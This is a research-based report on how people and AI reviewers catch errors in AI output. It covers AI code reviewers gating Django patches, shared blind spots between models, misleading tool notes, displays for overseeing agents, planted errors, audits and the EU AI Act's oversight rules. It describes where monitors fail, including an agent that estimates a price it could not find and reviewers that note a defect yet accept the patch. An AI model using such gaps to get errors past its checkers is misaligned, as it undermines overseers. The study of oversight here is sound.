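Some evidence suggests that people need to step in less as models improve. Anthropic's staff intervened less often in late 2025, while their coding agent succeeded more often on their hardest tasks. But this varies with the work. The Norwegian study found no measurable benefit from AI for experienced endoscopists, so a hospital that let their skills fade could not have counted on the software to make up for the loss.

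A low error rate can also rise suddenly. If the shop changes its returns policy and the model keeps applying the old one, many replies may be wrong the next morning, and the shop will need someone who can take over that day. Even if the model learns to handle every exception, someone who knows the returns rules must check a sample of its replies to confirm that it does. The shop would need far fewer such people than it once needed clerks, but it could do without them only if another model could judge the replies reliably.

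## AI reviewers in place of people

Most research on whether one model can judge another's work is about code, because tests can later show which model was right. An AI reviewer usually works where a human reviewer would, after an agent finishes a change and before anyone merges it. A company can pass the reviewer's comments to a person, or it can let the reviewer's verdict alone decide whether to merge the change. In the second case, any wrong change the reviewer accepts goes straight into the product.

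Shen and colleagues tested a gate of this kind in November 2026. Their reviewer, a Claude model running in Claude Code, got the original problem report and a copy of Django's code with the patch applied. It could open any file, run commands, and write and run its own tests, but it had no internet access. The researchers withheld the official fix, the scoring tests and any messages from the agent that wrote the patch. They instructed the reviewer to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to mention other concerns, such as style, only as feedback. The reviewer returned a pass or a fail, with its reasons.

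### How many wrong patches got through

Three models each reviewed the same 90 patches three times, at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. Every patch had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to the researchers' corrected labels, which relied mainly on the strengthened tests described earlier.

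| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4¢ |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5¢ |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0¢ |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3¢ |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7¢ |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7¢ |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2¢ |
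| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4¢ |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8¢ |

Even the best setting caught only 55% of the wrong patches. More effort made Opus better at recognising errors, not just more likely to reject patches. It caught 12 more wrong patches at high effort than at low, but rejected two of the 35 correct ones at both levels. Its d′, the measure of ability introduced earlier, rose from about 1.1 to 1.7, though two rejections give only a rough false-alarm rate.

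Nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort, at about 41 cents for each extra wrong patch caught. Going from medium to high caught one more, for $2.30. Sonnet and Haiku gained a lot from that last step, so the best setting for one model may not suit another. Shen and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance only for Opus, so the results for Sonnet and Haiku are more tentative.

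At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any recorded thinking, and six of them were wrong. This looks much like a clerk clicking "approve" without checking, except that the company can change how Opus reviews by changing its effort setting.

The figures also depend on what counts as wrong. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check something the problem report doesn't require, as the section on generated code explained. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of those 32 and 8 of the other 23 (35%). Many of the 17 acceptances may have been reasonable. With only the 23 patches, the researchers could no longer show that high effort beat low effort for any model. Opus 5.5 also sorted the patches into these two groups, so the group of 32 may include real errors of the kinds it tends to miss as a reviewer.

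Some AI reviewers found the defect and accepted the patch anyway. Across all settings, the models accepted a wrong patch 290 times. According to the models that classified the feedback, 111 of those reviews described the defect that made the patch wrong, and another 64 described part of it. These reviewers may have decided that the problem report didn't ask for the missing behaviour.

A company that looks only at the AI reviewer's verdict misses defects the reviewer describes in patches it accepts. At high effort, Opus rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and described the defect in 14 of the 25 it accepted. A person who acted on every such comment could have stopped 44 of the wrong patches. But that person would also have to read the comments on good patches, and Shen and colleagues didn't measure how often those raised similar concerns.

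### What the gate does to a stream of patches

Suppose Opus decides whether to accept each of 1,000 Django patches, and 16.7% of them are wrong, the same share that the strengthened tests rejected. At high effort, Opus accepts 45% of wrong patches and rejects 6% of correct ones.

| | Arrive | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 833 | 785 | 48 |
| Wrong | 167 | 76 | 91 |
| Total | 1,000 | 861 | 139 |

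The share of accepted patches that are still wrong is

(0.167 × 0.45) / (0.167 × 0.45 + 0.833 × 0.94) ≈ 8.8%.

The gate therefore reduces the share of accepted patches that are wrong from one in six to about one in eleven. The thousand reviews cost about $120, or $1.32 for each wrong patch stopped, and someone also has to spend time on the 139 rejected patches, a third of which are fine. If the 32 arguable patches in the experiment were acceptable, only about 24 of the 76 accepted patches counted as wrong would be wrong, just under 3% of all those accepted. With Haiku at low effort as the reviewer, 14.3% of the accepted patches would be wrong, which is hardly better than having no reviewer.

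This calculation uses a catch rate from an experiment in which most patches were wrong. That would be a serious problem with human checkers, who miss more errors when errors are rare. But Opus reviewed each patch with no information about the earlier ones, so a run of good patches couldn't affect how it reviewed the next one. Its catch rate should therefore hold up better than a person's when fewer patches are wrong, as long as the errors are of the same kind.

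How well AI reviewers catch errors depends a great deal on the kind of error. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of buggy programs. At the rates it reports, reviewers who saw 10 buggy programs and 90 correct ones would reject nearly all the buggy ones, along with about three correct ones. If they were also asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they would reject about five correct ones and catch hardly any more bugs. The bugs in those programs were planted deliberately, whereas Shen and colleagues used mistakes that agents had made naturally and that had already survived a set of tests.

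Several layers of checks can also work well together. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a system in which one model's code goes through automatic checks and a review by a second model, the "co-lead". The checks and review together stopped 64 of 65 planted defects, most of which would have got through without the co-lead. The models that caught the most defects as co-lead also rejected the most changes with no planted defect, but most of those objections named real weaknesses.

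### Shared blind spots

If one reviewer catches about half of the wrong patches, adding another looks like an easy improvement. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same ones. Suppose they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂.

If they aren't independent, it is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero when the misses are independent and positive when the same errors tend to fool both. Multiplying the result by the error rate p gives the rate of escaped errors.

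In the experiment on Django patches, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 13 of the same patches (24%). Both actually missed 21 (38%), which makes ρ about 0.57. In the stream of 1,000 patches, Opus alone would let 79 wrong ones through. Adding Haiku would reduce that to 64, whereas adding an equally good reviewer with independent misses would reduce it to 40.

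Running the same reviewer twice may help even less. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, no verdict changed. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found that a second pass caught every planted defect the first had caught, plus two or three more out of 24. The extra defects were all in a single test case, which is too little evidence to show that the second pass helps.

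The same formula applies when one model reviews another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an example in which one model is wrong 10% of the time and another 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases, so the better model would catch 95% of the other's mistakes. But if the better model is wrong only where the other is wrong too, both are wrong on 5% of cases, and it catches only half of the other's mistakes. A reviewer that gets 95% of its own answers right may therefore catch far fewer than 95% of the mistakes made by a model that resembles it.

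Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some overlap is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well. However, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Better models can still share fewer errors in total, since each makes fewer.

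People often recommend using a reviewer from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity to judge whether simple claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Much of the joint error came from how often each model was wrong on its own. On this evidence, a company should give more weight to a reviewer's accuracy than to how different it is from the model it checks. But the study didn't test models reviewing each other's writing, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may overlap more in that task.

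### Rules that the code doesn't contain

Some blind spots come from missing information. If the refund shop's returns period is 30 days and a draft says 14, a model that reviews the draft without seeing the policy can only guess whether 14 is wrong.

Zietsman (2026) tried this on a small scale in March. Each of three experiments used five short Python functions, each with one planted bug, and each reviewer examined every function five times. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook errors, such as a loop that stops too early, and Claude caught all of them every time.

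The other experiments used code that was wrong only by the conventions of some profession. Zietsman first found that the descriptions inside the code stated the right rule, so Claude was just comparing the code with its description. Without those descriptions, Claude still caught three of the five bugs every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never caught the fifth, which estimated interest rates between two known points using a sensible method that bond traders don't use.

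Four reviewers took part in the last experiment, two of them based on Anthropic's models. One function swapped the fuel reserves that international aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Gemini flagged the error in all five runs, and the other three reviewers missed it every time. Claude's reviews described the swapped figures as the official rule in every run. All four reviewers missed a violation of a rule about which medical codes can be used as a main diagnosis.

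These experiments are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the hypothesis that reviewers would miss them. Automatic checks based on written examples of correct behaviour caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote those examples knowing where the bugs were. Newer models may also have learned more published rules, but they can't have learned a rule that a company has never published. The accident with the descriptions suggests that giving the reviewer the rule is a simple remedy, because checking code against a stated rule is much easier.

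### Reassurance from other tools

AI reviewers often receive reports from other software and, like people, can rely on them too readily. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had 11 model configurations look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, with notes from a static-analysis tool. In some of the notes, they falsely stated that the code contained a safety check (a false assurance) or that it lacked one (a false alarm).

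False alarms did little harm. With true notes, the model deepseek-chat judged 67% of the repaired functions correctly. With false alarms, it judged 79% correctly because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances reduced detection of flawed functions. The same model detected 75% of them with true notes but 64% with false assurances, and detection fell by 19 points for two of the other models. Models seem to search for something when told it is missing and stop searching when told it is present.

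The model could often refute the false assurances, but it usually didn't dispute them during its reviews. It disputed only 28% of them, compared with 80% of the false alarms. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the claims in the assurances and 79% of those in the alarms. This is similar to how the students followed a faulty aid when they could have glanced at an accurate gauge.

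Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help a lot at first, but the gain mostly disappeared on new functions. Checking the claims in a separate step before the review was more reliable, raising deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66% on functions it hadn't seen. A second model gained half as much, which could be chance. True notes improved accuracy by only about two points. The experiment used isolated functions and invented notes, so it gives little evidence of how often a real tool would mislead a reviewer.

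Seeing the author's working may have a similar effect. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), models looked for planted errors in medical physics calculations. GPT-6 Luna caught 98.6% of the errors when it saw only the question and the result, but 89.5% of them when it saw the full worksheet. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest checkers, accepted two worksheets that used the wrong reference temperature but rejected the same calculations when it saw only the result. A reviewer that can't see the working presumably has to do its own calculation.

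### People and models on the same work

Comparisons of human and AI reviewers on the same changes usually start from what the people found. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. They collected 1,912 valid concerns that human reviewers had raised and had three AI reviewers examine the same changes with access to the full project. Each AI reviewer raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns, and together they raised 6.9%. The concerns that all three missed were often important enough to act on, and where the outcome was known, the people who wrote the changes had acted on 71% of them.

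Instruction files are especially hard for AI reviewers because nobody can test whether a rule is necessary or out of date, and the answer often depends on things only the project's members know. For ordinary code, Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which individual tools found 20% to 32% of what people had found, and another in which the best tool scored between 73% and 77%.

This method can't show that people are better reviewers overall. It counts only problems that people noticed, so people automatically get a perfect score and a model gets no credit for anything they overlooked. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions but raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful. People and models thus seem to notice rather different things, which is an argument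 for using both if someone has time to pick out the useful comments.

Combining AI and human reviewers doesn't necessarily help find serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save any time.

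None of these studies gave people and models the same set of known errors and counted how many each caught. The closest figures come from different tasks. Programmers supervising an agent fixed 39% of silent defects, and Opus at high effort rejected 55% of plausible but wrong patches. The realistic alternative to AI review is sometimes little or no review. More than 70% of the instruction-file changes that Yang and colleagues examined had received no substantive review from anyone.

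### Errors that experts missed

Models can also expose mistakes in work that experts believed was correct. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems with known answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Its score was initially lower because several of its answers disagreed with the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions.

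*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. It examined 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test. An audit rejected the model's answers to 98 questions, and traced 86 of the rejections to faults in the test and only eight to the model. In another set of 50 questions on the physics of materials, 30 were faulty. These rates are probably unusually high for expert work. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam favoured questions that earlier models had got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter.

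Models may also do checks that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several remarked that the AI reviewers had opened the papers' code and found problems in it. One thought a human reviewer wouldn't have looked there, although the error the AI reported, if real, would have undermined the paper's main data.

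In the physics tests, the models worked out their own answers without seeing the experts', rather than reviewing anyone's solution, and people used the disagreements to decide where to look. The refund shop could do the same by having a second model decide each claim from the order record alone, then sending the clerk only the claims the two models disagree on. This would miss any claim that both models got wrong in the same way. The physics comparison has the same limit, because if Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct.

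## What helps people catch errors

A remedy can work well against one kind of missed error and do nothing against another. Some remedies make the clerk check more often, while others make an error easier to see during a check. For example, when two models disagree about a refund claim, the shop can send the claim to the clerk, but the clerk still has to recognise which answer is wrong.

### Training with real failures

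Warning people that a system can fail has a mixed record. The physicians whom Qazi and colleagues studied did worse with flawed advice despite their training in AI. The students who followed a computer aid over accurate gauges did so even though they underestimated its reliability. Skitka reports in *Automation* that they thought it alerted them to about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Explicit teaching about automation bias did somewhat better in a related experiment. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues report in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

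Letting people experience failures can have a much larger effect. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid missed two out of ten faults for about half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

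In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one failure on the job as the second had from training. In a real workplace, though, that first failure may cause serious damage.

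The training did not make students less likely to follow wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students acted on its diagnosis, with roughly equal shares from both groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which the aid gave false diagnoses. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely for missed alarms. People seem to learn to distrust one function of a system while still trusting the others. The refund shop would therefore need practice drafts with every kind of error it cares about, including missing fraud flags, misread dates and invented rules.

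About one in five of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it, so training that makes people look more often wouldn't have helped them.

Practice with the aid took only an hour. It is less clear how long the benefit lasts, because the students faced the aid's failures the same day. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected people more than good experiences with it did. That is encouraging, but a clerk may see good drafts for a year, so the shop would probably have to repeat the training.

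### Answering for accuracy

Holding people accountable is meant to counter the temptation to save effort. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 181 students, who did a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who didn't.

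Airline pilots responded differently. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made them accountable, their performance didn't change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but the study hadn't assigned them to feel that way, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Perhaps pilots expect to answer for their flying whatever a researcher tells them, whereas students in a laboratory don't. If so, accountability will help most where people have never been asked how well they check.

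Holding people accountable costs little money, but it has side effects. A clerk who is blamed for every escaped error can avoid blame by rejecting more drafts, including good ones. A clerk whose manager counts replies per hour is accountable for speed rather than accuracy. A manager can also hold someone to account only for errors that come to light, so the shop needs a way to find them. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected twice as many wrong answers when they were given pay and feedback, and the feedback told them immediately whether they had been right.

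After an incident, firms often add a second approver, as Amazon reportedly did with senior sign-off. The evidence for having two people watch the same system is poor. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automated aid hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Both crew members saw the same screen and advice, so they had little chance to correct each other. A second person who works separately might do better, but that would take twice the labour.

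### Showing how sure the system is

If the model could show low confidence on the drafts it was likely to get wrong, a clerk with time to read only one draft in five closely could choose those.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether it helps to show people how confident an aid is in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots flew approaches in a simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them on how to respond. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw its confidence, updated continually. The pilots who saw the confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They were also better at judging the aid's accuracy.

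Showing users how confident a system is helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. A language model may assign as much confidence to a returns rule it invented as to a real one. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* addressed this problem by also querying other models. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. In three of the cases, the researchers had inserted a clinically significant error into the recommendation.

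Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also got a nudge, which consisted of a note on how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each case. According to the trial's registry entry, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

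The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who marked the answers didn't know which group each physician was in. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each. For comparison, a planted error lowered scores by roughly 23 points in the earlier trial by much the same team, although the model and physicians were different.

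That is a worthwhile effect for three extra model calls per case, but the interval is wide and includes effects too small to matter much. The trial also can't separate the effect of the note from that of the traffic light. The main doubt is whether the light would turn red for a model's own mistakes, because the researchers wrote the errors in this trial and models are often good at spotting planted errors. When several models share a weakness, all three could be confident in the same wrong answer, and the physician would see a green light on a case that needed a second look.

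### Deciding before seeing the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, 199 people chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to make it lower in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to either give their own answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait for it to appear. These groups followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than the first group.

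Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a problem for any firm whose staff can switch the feature off. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought, and Shaw and Nave found that those people were already less likely to adopt a chatbot's wrong answers. The designs therefore seem to give less help to the people who are more likely to adopt wrong answers.

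Forming an answer before seeing the AI's partly protects people from its errors. The teaching experts who scored videos before seeing the AI's scores seldom moved towards its planted errors. But *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows that good evidence, or what looks like it, can easily overcome a first opinion. It compared 736 pairs of answers from 46 physicians, with one answer in each pair given without help and the other with a language model's advice. The advice was useful overall, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

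The advice came with cited sources, and the physicians judged whether those sources supported it. The table shows what happened when the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Model wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

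A supporting citation was associated with a gain of 43 points when the model was right and a loss of 57 points when it was wrong. Citations would therefore improve the average result if the model corrects the physician at least four times for every three times it misleads them, which a good model easily will. For someone whose job is to catch the model's errors, though, the 57-point loss is the figure that matters, and it is alarming. The comparison wasn't randomised, and physicians who already found the advice convincing may have been readier to judge that its source supported it.

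The main drawback of deciding first is the time it takes. Suppose the clerk takes two minutes to decide a claim and half a minute to read a draft. Reading 100 drafts takes 50 minutes, but deciding each claim first brings the total to over four hours. The model then saves the shop little except the typing. The shop could reserve the method for large refunds or use it on a few claims a day, which would also keep the clerk in practice.

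### Displays that speed up checking

An agent that books tickets or compares prices may visit dozens of web pages, and people usually check its work by reading a long log of its steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make this easier in three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

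The researchers first watched people use the ordinary display while running several tasks at once. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. When the agent couldn't find the price for a child, it usually estimated it. Half of the people whose agent did this noticed the estimate, but none of those who noticed got the right answer.

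The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A flowchart shows the agent's plan, but a step in a sensible plan can still be carried out badly.

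In the final study, a new display put the requirements and assumptions next to the full log, with links between them. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
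| Confidence when people caught an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.5–3.7 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer good answers. So the new display didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them much more confident in the ones they missed. With only 12 participants, the saving in time could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is barely statistically significant.

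Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green tick beside each completed requirement. The ticks were based on the agent's own log, so a requirement wrongly logged as met still got a tick. A summary built this way can save a checker time, but it repeats the agent's mistakes in a more reassuring form. To help people catch those mistakes, a display would need information from a source other than the agent. For example, the refund shop could show the delivery date from the order record instead of the date in the model's account.

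### Planting errors on purpose

Airports address the problem of rare targets with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Whether the screener reports the picture or misses it, a message then explains that it was a test and gives the result. The method gives screeners something to find and feedback on their performance, and it lets the airport measure their catch rate.

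Real bombs are so rare that an airport can hardly find out whether planted items make screeners better at finding them. The nearest evidence is Wolfe and colleagues' laboratory finding that bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised both detection and false alarms. Planted items may therefore increase screeners' willingness to flag a bag more than their ability to tell a threat from a harmless object.

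Planting known errors is easier to defend as a way to measure how many errors a checker catches. Suppose the shop's model writes 1,000 drafts a week, 20 of them wrong, and the shop adds 50 drafts with known errors. The clerk now meets an error in about one draft in 15 instead of one in 50. If the clerk catches 20 of the planted errors, the catch rate is about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. Suppose the clerk also caught eight real errors that week. The shop would otherwise know only about those eight, but it can now estimate that there were about 8/0.4 = 20 real errors in total and that about 12 reached customers.

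If the planted errors are cruder than the model's own mistakes, the estimated catch rate will be too high, so the shop should copy them from errors that once got through. It also has to make sure that a planted refusal never goes out, even if the clerk approves it. Checking the extra drafts takes 5% more of the clerk's time. Staff may resent the tests if managers use them to punish people. A clerk who learns to recognise the planted drafts will catch only those.

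### Auditing a random sample

An audit of finished replies can show whether the other remedies are working.

Suppose the shop draws 300 replies at random from last month's and an auditor finds nothing wrong with any of them. The true error rate might still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of drawing 300 correct replies in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%. At any higher error rate, fewer than 5% of such samples would be free of errors. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the sample size.

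| Errors found in 300 replies | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

If a shop sent 10,000 replies in a month and an auditor found no errors in a sample of 300, up to about 1% of the replies, or 100, could still be wrong. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 replies without finding an error. At three minutes each, reading 300 replies takes 15 hours and reading 3,000 takes 150.

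The calculation also holds only if the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who spots only half of them is measuring p/2, so a clean sample of 300 puts the upper bound on p at about 2%. Auditors therefore need more time and better information than the clerk had, such as the order record and the current returns policy.

A simple random sample includes too few rare but costly cases to reveal much about them. If 100 of the 10,000 replies concern refunds above £200, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. The shop should sample those separately or read them all. It also needs to keep sampling, because last month's sample can't show the error rate after a policy change. If a change pushes the error rate to 5% overnight, a sample of 20 replies the next day has a 64% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

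### Human oversight as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to provide human oversight whether or not they think it's worthwhile. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but normally wouldn't cover a shop's refund model. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system.

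The article also mentions automation bias, and requires that overseers can remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because a second crew member helped so little in the flight experiments. Another article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

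These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety rules, such as lifts.

Ben Green had criticised such rules before the Act became law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that they require people to do something the evidence suggests they can't. Worse, the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who signs off each decision. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame. Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval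 before using it.

One reply is that Green's evidence counts only against badly designed oversight. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers can be effective if they have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own attention and conduct, and the right intentions. A clerk who has four seconds to check each draft lacks at least two of these, which a shop can fix.

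Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can stay aware of automation bias, not that they are free of it. This duty is possible to meet but weak, since awareness didn't stop Skitka's students from following the aid. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much of the duty on the companies that build the systems, when workload and working conditions also cause the bias, and that a requirement of awareness would be hard to enforce. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into what reduces automation bias.

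Green is most persuasive about rules that treat a person's presence as a safeguard without requiring anyone to measure how many errors that person catches. The criticism is weaker where somebody does measure this. For example, an employer that screens job applicants with AI could plant known errors among the recommendations its recruiters review, and publish how many they caught. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this.

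## When a human check is worth having

The refund shop can plant errors to measure how many mistakes its clerk catches, but the clerk also rejects some correct drafts. Whether the check does more good than harm depends on how often the clerk catches mistakes, how often the clerk rejects correct drafts, and how often the model is wrong.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose the model answers refund claims with a plain yes or no, and the customer gets the opposite answer whenever the clerk rejects the model's. Every error the clerk rejects then becomes a correct answer, and every correct answer the clerk rejects becomes an error. The check fixes a share p·d of all answers and spoils a share (1 − p)·f, so it lowers the total number of errors only if

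p·d > (1 − p)·f.

The two sides are equal when

p = f / (d + f).

A checker who catches 44% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs, like the teaching experts who scored videos, breaks even when the model's error rate is 0.10/0.54, or about 18.5%. If the model gets only 5 answers in 100 wrong, this checker fixes about two and spoils nine or ten, leaving about 12 wrong answers instead of five.

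The formula assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that nobody looks again at what the clerk rejects. Under those assumptions, it seems to rule out most human checks, because a shop would be unlikely to use a model that got 18.5% of claims wrong.

With written replies, a clerk who rejects a good draft usually rewrites it, which wastes time but doesn't harm the customer. If an error that gets through is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the condition becomes 10·p·d > (1 − p)·f, and the break-even error rate falls to 0.10/4.5, or about 2.2%.

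A second look lowers the false-alarm rate instead. Suppose a colleague reviews everything the clerk rejects and restores four in five of the correct answers and, by mistake, one in ten of the wrong ones. Together they catch 39.6% of errors and reject only 2% of correct answers.

| Break-even error rate | Both mistakes cost the same | Escaped error costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 18.5% | 2.2% |
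| Clerk, then a second look | 4.8% | 0.5% |

Including the clerk's wages raises these figures. If an escaped error costs the shop £20, a false alarm £2 and the half-minute spent reading a draft 25p, the clerk's check pays for itself only when at least 5% of drafts are wrong, up from 2.2% without wages.

The clerk's two rates also change with the error rate, because people who rarely see errors tend to reject fewer answers, both correct and wrong. For example, a clerk might have the same ability as the teaching experts (a d′ of 1.13) and be exactly as strict as they should be when 5% of answers are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. That clerk would reject fewer than one in a thousand correct answers but would catch only about 2% of the errors, so the check would make little difference to the shop.

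### When people do no better than the AI alone

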